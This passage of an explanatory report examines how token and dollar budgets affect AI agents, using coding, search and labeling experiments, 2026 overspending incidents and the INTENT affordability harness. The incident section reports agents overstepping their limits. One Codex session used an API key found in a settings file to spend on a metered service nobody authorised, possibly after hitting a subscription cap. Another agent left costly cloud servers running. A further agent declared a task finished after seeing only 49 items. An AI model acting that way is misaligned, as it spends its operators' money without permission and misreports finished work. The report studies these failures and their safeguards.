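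A better search engine helped more than planning did. In a separate test on HotpotQA with no search limit, McCleary and Ghawaly added search by meaning to a keyword search engine, which raised accuracy by 6.4 points. When a small model then re-scored the top 100 results and passed on the best five, the total gain rose to 9.3 points, compared with 5.7 for planning. Qwen3 14B gained 17.9 points from the better engine and o4-mini only 1.1, probably because o4-mini was already right more than 90 percent of the time. Re-scoring takes some computation but uses none of the agent's search budget.

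## Telling coding agents their budget, and only enforcing it

The Budget Tracker gave search agents both a running balance and a page of advice, so either could explain its gains. Nabi and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a placebo. They gave some agents a sentence stating their budget, and others a sentence of about the same length unrelated to budgets. Across 5,835 runs, open models from the Qwen family repaired short programs. Most runs used Qwen3-Coder-30B, and a small share used the much weaker Qwen3-4B.

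### The repair loop and its cap

The agent receives a Python program with a bug and replies with a complete corrected version. The harness immediately runs hidden tests on it. If every test passes, the run ends in success. Otherwise, the harness reports how many tests passed, but not which ones, and the agent tries again. A run also ends after ten turns or after three replies without code.

The main test uses 136 programs from HumanEvalFix, a public benchmark, with four runs per program, or 544 runs in each condition. The budget is 1,532 tokens, twice the figure Nabi and colleagues set for one attempt after some trial runs. Each call's full prompt and reply count toward the budget. Before each call, the harness reserves 512 tokens for the reply and ends the run if the total could exceed the budget.

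This reserve makes the cap tighter than it looks. Suppose the first prompt is 200 tokens and the reply is 250, so the first call uses 450. With 30 tokens of feedback, the second prompt is 480 tokens. Adding the 512 in reserve brings the total to 1,442, which is under the cap, so the agent gets a second attempt. If the first reply had been 350 tokens, the total would have been 1,642, which is over the cap, and the run would have ended with 982 tokens unspent. Capped runs used about 600 tokens on average, even though the harness ended 39 to 47 percent of them for lack of budget.

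### Five conditions

The budget sentence gives a limit of 1,532 tokens, counting both input and output. The neutral sentence describes the task as one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations.

| Condition | Added sentence | Cap enforced | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Info-only | Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
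| Silent | None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Neutral | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Announced | Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The placebo is necessary because any extra sentence can change a model's output, regardless of content. The announced agents' success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than the silent agents', but the placebo agents' was 7.2 points higher, so the gain over the silent agents is not evidence that knowing the budget helps. Compared with the placebo, announcing the budget changed the success rate by −2.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). The difference could be due to chance, but a benefit of more than 0.7 points is unlikely. Nabi and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of less than 10 points would be too small to matter.

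The neutral sentence states that the model is being evaluated, which may make the model more careful. If so, the comparison could hide a small benefit from the budget sentence. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they tested only one wording of the neutral sentence.

### What the cap costs

Enforcing the cap without telling the agents about it lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per solved task almost twelvefold. These agents saw the same prompts as the baseline agents, so the cap couldn't have changed how they worked. The success rate fell because the cap ended some runs that would have succeeded later.

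Those later successes took many more tokens. The baseline agents solved 109 more tasks than the silent agents but used about 5.1 million more tokens, or 47,000 per additional success. Runs that never succeeded used much of that, so a somewhat looser cap might have kept many of the successes with far fewer tokens. On 18 programs from another benchmark, QuixBugs, agents solved 63.0 percent with a budget for about one attempt, 70.8 percent with a budget for two and 82.4 percent with a budget for four.

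A cap also doesn't have to end the run for good. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates Anthropic's dollar caps with an agent that writes a market report. The agent had a 10-cent cap and had spent 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before it had written anything. The platform paused the session and kept its files and history. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. A pause lets the operator decide whether more work is worth paying for, whereas the agents in Nabi and colleagues' experiment failed.

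### A stated budget that nothing enforced

The info-only agents were told they had 1,532 tokens but used 9,281 on average, about six times their budget and only 8 percent less than the agents that were told nothing.

A typical run probably used far fewer tokens than the average, though. The info-only and announced agents had the same prompt, and 57.9 percent of the announced runs succeeded before the cap could stop them, so more than half of the info-only runs probably finished within the budget too. The high average comes from agents that kept failing. In 121 of the 544 runs, the agent continued until it reached the hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, 26 times its stated budget. If those runs used 38,000 tokens each, they account for about nine tenths of the total, and the other 423 runs averaged about 1,100 tokens.

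The 8 percent saving isn't good evidence of restraint either. The info-only agents solved 16 more tasks than the baseline agents and hit the ceiling 15 fewer times, which is enough to explain the whole saving. Nabi and colleagues didn't test the neutral sentence without a cap, so the small rise in successes may have nothing to do with the budget.

The exact size of the overspending is uncertain, because the published settings make it hard to see how any run reached 40,000 tokens. Most starting prompts had 254 tokens or fewer. Ten replies of the maximum length would bring the total to about 31,000 tokens, even with the growing history counted at every call. Feedback would have to add about 200 tokens per turn to make up the difference, but it consisted only of a count of the tests passed.

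More importantly, the agents had no sensible way to stop. After a failed attempt, an agent could write another program or send replies without code until the harness ended the run, and both used tokens. The budget sentence also lacked an instruction to stay within the limit, as did the web-search experiment with an imaginary $10,000. Stating a budget in the prompt didn't keep failing runs short, but the experiment can't show whether these agents would have stopped if they had been able to.

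### Countdowns, other wordings and a tighter cap

Nabi and colleagues also varied how they told capped agents about the budget, with 138 runs for each version.

| What the agent was told | Solved |
|---|---|
| Remaining budget after every turn | 58.0% |
| A neutral line after every turn | 58.7% |
| The budget, plus "Plan your work and stay within this budget" | 56.5% |
| The budget, plus a warning that exceeding it ends the attempt | 54.3% |
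| A budget of 1,020 tokens, which leaves out the 512 in reserve | 58.7% |

None of these versions did noticeably better than the original announcement, at 57.9 percent, though the groups are too small to rule out modest effects. Bai and colleagues found that models underestimate their token use, so an agent might ignore a budget because it doesn't know how much it has spent. The countdown meant agents no longer had to track their own spending, but it didn't noticeably help.

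Announcing a tighter budget, for a single attempt, had seemed to raise success on the QuixBugs programs by 7.4 points. Nabi and colleagues then tested a cap of 1,000 tokens on the 136 main programs, with 408 runs per condition. The silent and announced agents each solved 57.4 percent, while the placebo agents solved 61.5 percent. The difference between announced and placebo agents was −4.2 points, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2, so the apparent benefit did not recur and announcing the budget may even have done slight harm.

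Luck also affected these results. The silent agents solved more tasks with 1,000 tokens than with 1,532, although a tighter cap can't help an agent that doesn't know about it. Their main result, at 1,532 tokens, was therefore probably a few points too low by chance. If so, the cap lowered the solve rate by somewhat less than 20 points, and the benefit of the neutral sentence was closer to four points than seven.

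Nabi and colleagues also renamed the functions in 46 of the programs, in case the model had memorized the solutions. The announced agents solved 38.0 percent of these and the placebo agents 34.8 percent. With the original names, the announced agents had solved fewer of the same programs than the placebo agents, 54.3 percent compared with 61.4 percent. A real effect of announcing the budget should be more consistent than this, although the renamed test had only 92 runs per condition.

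The Qwen3-4B results provide almost no evidence on this question. The model solved four of 36 tasks without a cap and none of 108 with one, whether or not it was told the budget.

### Little room to plan

The main cap allowed only one or two attempts in most runs, so the agents had little to decide. They could save tokens only by writing a shorter reply so that another attempt would fit. Even that seems to have helped little, since the agents did about as well with 1,000 tokens as with 1,532. In each of the three capped conditions, the successful runs and the runs ended by the cap account for all 544 runs, so no agent stopped for any other reason.

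Knowing the budget also couldn't help an agent submit its work on time, because the harness tested every program as soon as the agent wrote it. But an agent that edits files over dozens of turns and then has to submit them can stop exploring, settle for a simpler repair or skip a final check if it knows its budget is running out.

Qwen3-Coder-30B is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Nabi and colleagues ran it in a compressed form on ordinary processors. They had planned to run their main test with a frontier model on problems from real software projects, but never did because they couldn't afford the cloud service. Their budgets are far smaller than those in commercial use. Anthropic doesn't accept a task budget below 20,000 tokens, which is 13 times the study's main cap, and recommends starting with a budget that would cover 99 percent of the operator's usual tasks.

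### Longer repairs with a limit on turns

Gao and Peng (*More with Less*, 2025) tested stronger models on 100 real software issues. Their agent could search and edit files and run commands, and it had to call a tool to declare the task done. They first ran it without a turn limit, then set limits based on how many turns those runs took. After every tool result, the harness showed the agent how many turns it had left.

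| Model | Solved without a limit | Tightest limit | Solved with reminders | Without reminders | Loosest limit | Solved with reminders | Without reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 44 turns | 60% | 24% | 64 turns | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 19 turns | 26% | 20% | about 45 turns | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | about 39 turns | 49% | 24% | about 66 turns | 57% | 54% |

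The reminders appear to help greatly, especially Sonnet under its tightest limit, but the figures without reminders are estimates. Gao and Peng calculated them from the unlimited runs, counting a success as a failure if it took more turns than the limit. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a silent cap, because an agent that doesn't know about the cap will work the same way until it's cut off. The weak point is the assumption that the harness discards an interrupted agent's edits. Some of these agents had probably already fixed the bug and were only checking their work. A harness like SWE-agent's, which submits whatever edits exist, would have submitted those fixes.

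However, saving unfinished work doesn't always remove the need for a warning. The harness in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* graded whatever file the agent had left in the required place, but agents without a command count still tended to leave nothing there.

Another of Gao and Peng's comparisons gives better evidence that a stated limit changes behavior. They told some agents their full turn limit at the start. They told others a lower limit, and gave them extra turns, up to the same total, only if they ran out. With Sonnet, agents that started with 52 turns solved 63 tasks for $384. Agents that started with 44 turns, and could receive eight more, solved 64 tasks for $324. The lower starting limit reduced the cost by 6 to 24 percent in all six such comparisons, which covered three models and two pairs of limits. The number of tasks solved differed by at most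 three out of 100.

Both groups saw reminders throughout and had the same total limit, so neither extra text nor a stricter cap is a likely explanation. The agents seem to have finished sooner because they believed they had fewer turns, which is budget conditioning. However, each comparison uses only a single set of runs.

### Reconciling the coding and search results

The Budget Tracker raised the accuracy of search agents by 1.0 to 2.6 points, while Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from stating the budget. One explanation is that the tracker's gain didn't come from the budget information. A neutral sentence helped the repair agents more than the tracker helped the search agents, and Liu and colleagues didn't test a placebo. A neutral sentence might do nothing for a search agent, but without that test, the gain is weak evidence that knowing the remaining budget helps.

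The tracker's larger gain on coding tasks is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues used mini-swe-agent, a harness that ends a run when the agent issues a submit command or exceeds a limit (Gulati, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, 2025). The tracker raised the success rate by 18.6 points with a limit of 50 tool calls, but by only 7.0 points, from 63.0 to 70.0 percent, with a limit of 70, which would have cut off fewer runs. This is the pattern to expect if the tracker mainly helps agents submit before the limit. The strategy advice may also contribute, but it doesn't obviously explain on its own why the gain shrinks as the limit rises.

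The type of budget may matter too. An agent can count turns and tool calls much more easily than tokens, and it can plan around having ten searches left, so Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on turns. But their countdown already removed the need to count tokens, and the agents still had few ways to use the information. A placebo test on long repairs, where the agent has to submit its own work, would better show whether knowing the budget helps.

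## Long tasks in which nothing stops the spending

The repair agents in Nabi and colleagues' experiment could make only one or two attempts and had no sensible way to end a failing run. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom. In its benchmark, BOTTLED, an agent gets a file of several million items to label, a graphics processor, ten hours and a budget of five million tokens. It can check its balance at any time, and it ends the run itself when it has finished. In the main experiment, the harness stopped any agent that used up its budget, but Sonthalia and colleagues removed this cut-off in a follow-up.

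### About one token per item

| Task | Items | What the agent has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| MAVE | 4.77 million | The value of an attribute, such as the material, from an Amazon product listing |
| ESCI | 2.62 million | A judgment of how well a product matches a shopper's search |
| RAID | 5.62 million | An estimate of how likely it is that a language model wrote a document |

The budget counts each kind of token at a different weight:

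Tokens used = I + C/10 + 2·O

I is new input, C is input that the provider reads from its cache, and O is output. The total covers the agent's own steps and any calls its scripts make to the same model, which is the only one it may call. With 100,000 tokens of history, each further step uses at least 10,000 weighted tokens, so 500 steps would exhaust the budget before the agent had labeled anything.

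A budget of five million tokens is too small for a model to read every item. Sonthalia and colleagues used a whole budget to have GLM 5.3 Flash, an inexpensive model, label items one at a time. It labeled 12,765 items from MAVE, 9,412 from ESCI and 6,567 from RAID. At that rate, labeling all of MAVE would take about 374 budgets, and all of RAID about 856.

The agent therefore has to build something cheaper, such as a small model trained on a few thousand labeled examples, or a program that applies rules. Sonthalia and colleagues call this "bottling" and divide its cost into two parts:

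C = C_build + Σ c_exec(x_i)

C_build is what the agent spends on exploring, labeling, training and checking, and c_exec(x_i) is what it then spends on each item. c_exec(x_i) was almost always zero, because a small model running on the agent's own GPU uses no tokens from the budget.

The agent therefore has to decide whether the expected improvement justifies using more tokens. Suppose it has already trained a small model for MAVE and has a million tokens left for labeling. At GLM 5.3 Flash's rate of about 392 tokens per label, it can label roughly 2,550 more training examples. If these raise the small model's accuracy by one percentage point, the model gets another 47,700 items right, which works out to 21 tokens per item. If they don't improve accuracy, the million tokens are wasted. The agent has no answer key, so it has to estimate the benefit from examples it has labeled itself.

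The agent also has to leave time to apply the result. A small model that processes 200 documents a second takes almost eight hours to process RAID. Unused tokens don't raise the score, so using up the budget is harmless if a complete set of answers is already in place.

### Results for ten models

Each model attempted each task twice. The MAVE and ESCI scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both wrong and missed answers. The RAID score is the chance that a random AI-written document gets a higher estimate than a random human-written one, so guessing scores 0.5. The harness replaces missing answers with uninformative ones, and the overall score is the fraction of the gap between these filler answers and a perfect result that the model closes. The last column is the average cost of a run.

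| Model | MAVE | ESCI | RAID | Overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.461 | 0.499 | 0.713 | 42.1% | $29.02 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.336 | 0.472 | 0.742 | 38.7% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.292 | 0.375 | 0.822 | 38.6% | $6.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.248 | 0.437 | 0.774 | 36.5% | $11.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.405 | 0.265 | 0.730 | 31.6% | $4.44 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.161 | 0.415 | 0.710 | 28.4% | $0.77 |
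| GLM 5.3 | 0.429 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 27.8% | $8.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.583 | 17.1% | $7.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.500 | 6.1% | $11.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.001 | 0.248 | 0.544 | 5.0% | $0.22 |

A good investment could save tens of thousands of dollars. Sonthalia and colleagues also had each model answer a random sample of 1,000 items one at a time. Opus 5 scored 0.483 on MAVE this way, and they estimate that processing the full file would have cost $27,914. Its bottled solution scored 0.461 for $31.40.

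Most runs lost much more than that. In 48 of the 60, the score fell below the statistical margin around the same model's item-by-item score. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 both scored around 0.44 on MAVE when they answered one item at a time, but their bottled solutions scored 0.405 and 0.154. In both of its runs, Sonnet downloaded a small general-purpose model and applied it to the whole file without training it. One run used 4.68 million tokens and scored 0.194. The other used 1.00 million and scored 0.113. It left four fifths of its budget unused, which would have been enough for thousands of training examples.

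A fixed script would often have spent the money better than the agent did. Sonthalia and colleagues trained two very small models on the labels that GLM 5.3 Flash produced with one budget, using standard settings and no tuning. The better of the two beat 31 of the 60 agent runs, and 21 runs did worse than both.

Some agents stopped far too early. On ESCI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that displayed only the first 49 lines and a notice that the output had been cut off. The agent concluded that there were 49 items, answered those, and declared the task complete. It had nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so the run would score very well if judged only on budget compliance.

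### Running out with nothing to show

The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs for using up their tokens. None ran out of time. In 13 of the 21, the agent had already delivered its answers, so the limit only kept it from improving them. The other eight runs had not delivered the required file. Four of these were by GPT-5.6 Sol, and one each by Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

These agents' instructions advised them to check their remaining tokens and time regularly, and warned that the harness would stop when either ran out. In one MAVE run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentions "keeping an eye on the budget." The agent then launched a script that sent thousands of items to the model, one after another, and soon ran out of tokens.

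An agent that makes one search at a time can decide after each result whether to keep spending, but it can't do that while waiting for a script like this one to make thousands of calls. This agent could have built a spending limit into the script, since every response from the model included the number of tokens charged. It could also have written a rough set of answers first and spent the rest of the budget improving them, so that it wouldn't risk ending with nothing.

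With only two runs per task, one such failure greatly lowers a model's average. Opus 5 averaged 0.713 on RAID, and Sonthalia and colleagues mention that one of its runs scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.50, the same as filler answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's averages on both ESCI and RAID also equal the filler scores. Its place near the bottom of the table is weak evidence of how well it can train a small model, because it effectively delivered nothing on two of the three tasks.

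### The same runs without the cut-off

To find out how much the limit had hurt these agents' performance, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 stopped runs from the beginning. The budget was still five million tokens, but the harness no longer ended the run when an agent reached it. Unlike the info-only repair agents, these agents could end a run at any time.

The table shows the largest gains Sonthalia and colleagues report, along with GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller gain on ESCI. Each figure is a model's average after the new runs replaced the stopped ones.

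| Model and task | With the cut-off | Without it | Share of item-by-item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MAVE | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ESCI | 0.198 | 0.272 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, RAID | 0.500 | 0.800 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5, RAID | 0.713 | 0.929 | over 100% |

On the benchmark's overall measure, the new runs would raise GPT-5.6 Sol from 6 percent to about 36 percent, close to Qwen 3.8 Max. But across all the models, the number of runs that fell short of the item-by-item score dropped only from 48 to 47. Most agents had used their budget poorly for reasons that more tokens didn't fix.

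Even the large gains may have come partly from trying again rather than from extra spending. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only runs that had hit the limit. Many of these had gone badly, and a second attempt at a bad run will usually go better even under the same rules. Repeating the 21 runs with the cut-off still in place would have shown how much of the improvement came from trying again. Opus 5's results on RAID suggest that it could be a lot. Five million tokens were enough for the 0.925 run to score nearly as well as the new average, and the failed run fell short because it did not deliver a file.

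*Agent in a Bottle* doesn't report how many tokens the new runs used, which of them went past five million, or whether any stopped inside the budget on the second attempt. These omissions matter because the experiment comes close to testing whether an agent will stop by itself at a stated limit, and the scores only show how the work turned out.

The agents apparently didn't know that they could overspend, either. Sonthalia and colleagues describe the settings as identical apart from the disabled cut-off and print no separate prompt for the new runs, so the agents were presumably still told that the harness would stop them. An agent that went past the limit may therefore have lost track of its spending and expected the harness to stop it. A clearer sign of disregard would be an agent that checked its balance, saw that nothing was left, and started another large batch of labels. Finding such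 cases would require records of what each agent did after its budget reached zero.

### Agents that ran up large bills in 2026

Outside experiments, agents' instructions often include no budget. This was the case in several expensive accidents in 2026, so those accidents are evidence of what agents do by default, not of whether agents obey a limit.

In May, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practice running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a participant's account, reproduces the agent's first message. The agent explained that its user wanted an index of the network, that it had a key to an Amazon Web Services account, and that the work had to be finished the following week, before the key expired. The message did not mention a budget. The operator shut the agent down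 after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the operator had set no spending limit. The agent rented five servers with 48 processors each for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Most of the bill came from failed attempts to set up the system, because the agent redeployed the whole design after each error and left duplicate servers running. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the operator, so these details are less reliable than those in Lan Tian's post. Some DN42 participants also tried to exhaust the agent with misleading advice and "tarpits," traps that feed automated readers endless junk, which may have made the episode longer and more expensive.

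The failure resembles the late recognition of hopeless runs in forecasting experiments, but the consequences are worse. An agent that repeats a failed deployment can leave behind resources that are billed by the hour, while repeating a failed code repair costs only a one-time charge for the tokens.

In a better-documented case from July, a developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and ran on a ChatGPT subscription. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes how one session wrote its own scripts to send the work to OpenAI's metered service, which charges by the token. The key for that service was in a settings file in the folder where the agent was working. In one day, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They could also switch to Google's Gemini, and Google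 charged for some of the work.

The developer had told each session to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions prohibited using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the metered service, its price or any spending limit. The developer had assumed that an agent would ask before spending money because, in their experience, Claude Code always had. Other users in the discussion thought that the agent had treated access to a key as permission to spend.

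The excerpts from the session's record don't establish the post's account, in which the agent ran out of its subscription allowance and then found another way to continue. By the developer's line numbers, the first script appears at the beginning of the record and the message about the subscription limit at the end. If the record is chronological, the agent was already using the metered service before that message appeared. The order matters because working around a limit that had just stopped it would be more troubling than ordinary overspending, though in either case the agent spent money that nobody had offered it.

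The agent tried six items before running a full batch, and it designed one script not to start until all 1,367 results from the previous stage were complete. The published excerpts show no comparable check on cost.

Agents can also spend heavily through a payment method the user has already set up. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes how a Codex agent on a remote computer repeatedly reviewed the same data while he was traveling. OpenAI topped up his account $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day, until he had spent just under $500. He had never set a limit on the top-ups. When he asked Codex what had happened, its answer was that the agent had taken his project's prompt too literally, but a model's explanation of an earlier run is weak evidence about its cause.

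Sometimes the harness is responsible for much of the spending. Codex has a "goal" mode that keeps the agent working toward an objective, and the session that used the metered service was in this mode. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* explains that goal mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, so an agent that needs another program to finish can't save money by waiting. It keeps checking, and each check re-reads a history that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Only 52 of the 3,808 sessions in the company's archive used goal mode, but they accounted for half of all input tokens. Goal mode probably attracts longer jobs, so not all of that was waste.

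Helper agents multiply the spending. According to rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a single prompt to Claude Code led to 23 hours of work, and 22 long-lived helpers used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. Even if all of them had been cache reads at the Opus 5.5 rate of 20 cents per million, they would have cost more than $700.

These accounts can't show how often agents overspend, because people rarely write about an agent that cost what they expected. They also include no comparison with the same agent under a stated budget. An instruction such as "Don't use any paid service without asking" might have prevented the $453 bill, and the developer now includes a similar rule in every task. Experiments are needed to show whether agents would reliably follow it.

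### Spending alerts and hard limits

The developer with the $453 bill had a monthly spending limit of $600 on the company's OpenAI account, with alerts at 80 and 100 percent, but the bill for July came to $812.47. The developer concluded that the limit had only triggered notifications and had not stopped the spending.

A spending alert notifies a person when the recorded cost passes a threshold, but the agent keeps working until someone acts on the alert. A hard limit, such as Anthropic's session budgets, makes the service refuse further requests. Providers may call either control a "limit," "budget" or "cap," so an operator can't tell from the name whether it will block requests.

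After the threshold, the additional cost under an alert is roughly

Additional cost = r × (b + h)

where r is the rate of spending, b is the delay before the cost appears in the billing system, and h is the time a person takes to respond. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, reports a warning from practitioners that cloud billing runs about a day behind what agents spend. The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour. At that rate, it would have passed a $100 threshold in about 22 minutes, but with a delay of one day, the alert would have arrived after about $6,600 of spending. By then, the operator had already shut the agent down.

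Even with immediate billing data, a person may respond too slowly to prevent a large bill. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case that he credits to a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial firm kept trying to correct a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. In Churchill's reading, nobody had given the agent a limit. At a steady pace, the agent would have spent $500 in the first 36 seconds, and more than $8,000 while a person took ten minutes to respond to an alert.

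A delay in billing can also weaken a hard limit, since a provider can't cut off spending it hasn't yet counted. This may be why the bill reached $812 despite the $600 limit. The developer couldn't tell whether the limit was purely advisory or OpenAI had tried to enforce it using figures that lagged behind a sudden burst of requests.

An agent running on prepaid credit normally has to stop when the balance reaches zero, but automatic top-ups remove that limit. If Albergotti had turned them off, his agent could have spent only what was already in the account. The developer's account recharged three times during the burst, for a total of $329.25.

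A limit also covers only the account it is set on. The ChatGPT subscription limit had no effect on OpenAI's metered service, and an OpenAI limit has no effect on Google's charges. Codex's request log didn't include the metered calls because they came from separate programs the agent had started. A harness that adds up only its own calls to the model would have missed them too. The most reliable protection in this case would have been to prevent the agent from accessing the keys.

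Hard limits can stop an agent before it finishes, as in the eight BOTTLED runs that ended without answers. For a business, they can also disrupt other services. The developer's Gemini key also served a live application, so a limit that stopped the agent could have taken the application offline. The developer recommends a separate key for each service. This would let an operator cut off an agent without cutting off customers, and see from the bill which service had spent the money.

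## Checking affordability before each call

A harness can check before each call whether the agent can afford both that call and the rest of its plan, so that a hard limit doesn't stop the agent halfway through its work. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* introduced a system called INTENT in February 2026 that does this for agents that pay for every request to an outside service.

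### Overspending with the balance in view

The researchers tested INTENT on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark that draws on real online services. For each task, they selected 20 related tools and gave each a random price between 5 and 50 credits. Every task had a budget of 50 credits, so two calls at the average price of 27.5 would exceed it. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answer a success.

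In the prompted condition, the agent saw every price and, after each call, how much it had spent and how much was left, but nothing stopped it from overspending. GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget on 32.8 percent of the tasks, down from 65.5 percent without any cost information, and GPT-5 nano on 12.4 percent, down from 75.3 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining overspending to repeated retries and unproductive exploration. Both models are small and inexpensive and date from 2025, although the researchers describe them as strong.

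### How INTENT checks a plan

1. The agent writes out its reasoning and proposes a call. The harness holds the call back.
2. A small model makes up a successful response to the call, and the agent continues as if the response were real. This repeats until the agent is ready to answer, which produces a list of the calls it still expects to make.
3. A second small model estimates each call's chance of giving the agent what it wants. INTENT assumes that the agent will repeat a failed call until it works, so a call with price c and success chance ρ has an expected cost of c/ρ.
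4. INTENT allows the proposed call if its price fits within the remaining budget B and γ × Σ(c/ρ) ≤ B, where the sum covers the whole list.
5. Otherwise, the harness shows the agent the predicted calls with their prices and success chances, and the agent makes a new plan.

The number γ sets how cautious the check is. The researchers used 0.5, so a plan can pass even if its expected cost is twice the remaining budget. They consider c/ρ pessimistic because it ignores anything an agent learns from a failed attempt. The guarantee against overspending comes from the other condition, which requires the remaining budget to cover the next call.

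INTENT uses a few shortcuts to reduce computation. If the agent's next call matches a plan that INTENT has already approved, the harness allows it without a new simulation. INTENT also allows an affordable call if the agent proposes it again right after a rejection. It removes a tool for the rest of the task if the tool has less than a 10 percent chance of success.

### An example with Google's accounts

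In one task, a user wanted Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The prompted agent had a budget of 50 credits and spent 38 on the cash flow data. It planned to use the remaining 12 on the balance sheet, but that cost 23, so it ended at 61 credits, 11 over budget.

Under INTENT, the agent proposed the same first call, to be followed by an income statement for 11 credits. The harness blocked the first call, and the agent tried two other sources of cash flow data.

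| Cash flow tool | Price | Chance of success | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 38 | 35% | 109 | Blocked |
| Second proposal | 7 | 2% | 350 | Blocked |
| Third proposal | 9 | not reported | not reported | Allowed |

The first plan had an expected cost of about 120 credits, including the income statement. Half of that is 60, more than 50. The second tool was much cheaper but almost certain to fail, and half its expected cost was 175. With the third tool, the agent bought the cash flow data for 9 credits, the income statement for 11 and the balance sheet for 23, or 43 in total.

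The researchers present this run as a success, but part of the answer is wrong. The user asked for the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. The agent had no figure for current liabilities, so it subtracted shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which gives a meaningless number. The agent made this error even though it stayed within budget, and a small model acting as judge may miss errors like it.

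### How much the planning adds

The table compares INTENT with the prompted agent and with two other methods that block unaffordable calls, DFSDT and BATS. DFSDT is a search procedure that backs up and tries another route when a call would exceed the budget. BATS is the framework built around the Budget Tracker. The table gives token use relative to an agent with no cost information.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Over budget | Tokens | GPT-5 nano: solved | Over budget | Tokens |
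|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 65.5% | 1.00 | 18.1% | 75.3% | 1.00 |
| Prices and balance in prompt | 30.9% | 32.8% | 0.56 | 48.5% | 12.4% | 0.76 |
| DFSDT | 44.9% | 0% | 1.14 | 57.2% | 0% | 1.08 |
| BATS | 53.0% | 0% | 4.13 | 52.8% | 0% | 5.76 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 0% | 1.70 | 76.0% | 0% | 2.40 |

The zeros come from the enforcement, so the success rates are more informative. Every overspent task counts as a failure, so blocking unaffordable calls should raise the success rate even if the agent plans no better. Among tasks where they stayed within budget, the prompted agents solved 46 percent with GPT-4.1 mini and 55 percent with GPT-5 nano. DFSDT's results are close to those figures, which suggests that it helped mainly by preventing overspending.

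INTENT solved about 19 percentage points more of the tasks than DFSDT with both models, and that gain must come from better choices. With GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT solved twice as many tasks as the prompted agent and spent 24.9 credits per task instead of 43.4. The researchers estimate that only about 82 percent of the tasks could be solved within 50 credits.

Simpler versions of INTENT did almost as well. GPT-4.1 mini solved 60.2 percent when INTENT checked only the expected cost of the next call, and 59.3 percent when it looked ahead but assumed that every call would work. Either half of the calculation alone therefore gives most of the gain. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since removing one of the time-saving shortcuts raised the success rate by 1.5 points.

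### When prices change

INTENT's estimate of whether a tool will work doesn't depend on the tool's price, so INTENT can use a new price in its formula without retraining. This is one reason the researchers preferred planning to training, although *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) pursues the same flexibility through training.

One test of this changed the prices of the tools the benchmark lists as a standard solution to each task by up to 50 percent in either direction, leaving other prices alone. The prompted agent's success rate depended heavily on the price change, while INTENT's varied much less. INTENT on a tight budget also did about as well as the prompted agent on a much larger one.

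Some of the prompted agent's losses would have occurred even if it had responded sensibly to prices, because a higher price on a necessary tool leaves less money for everything else. Success rates alone can't show how often either agent switched to a cheaper substitute. Prices stayed fixed within each task, so this test was easier in one respect than CostBench, where prices changed while the agent worked.

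### Giving the agent probabilities

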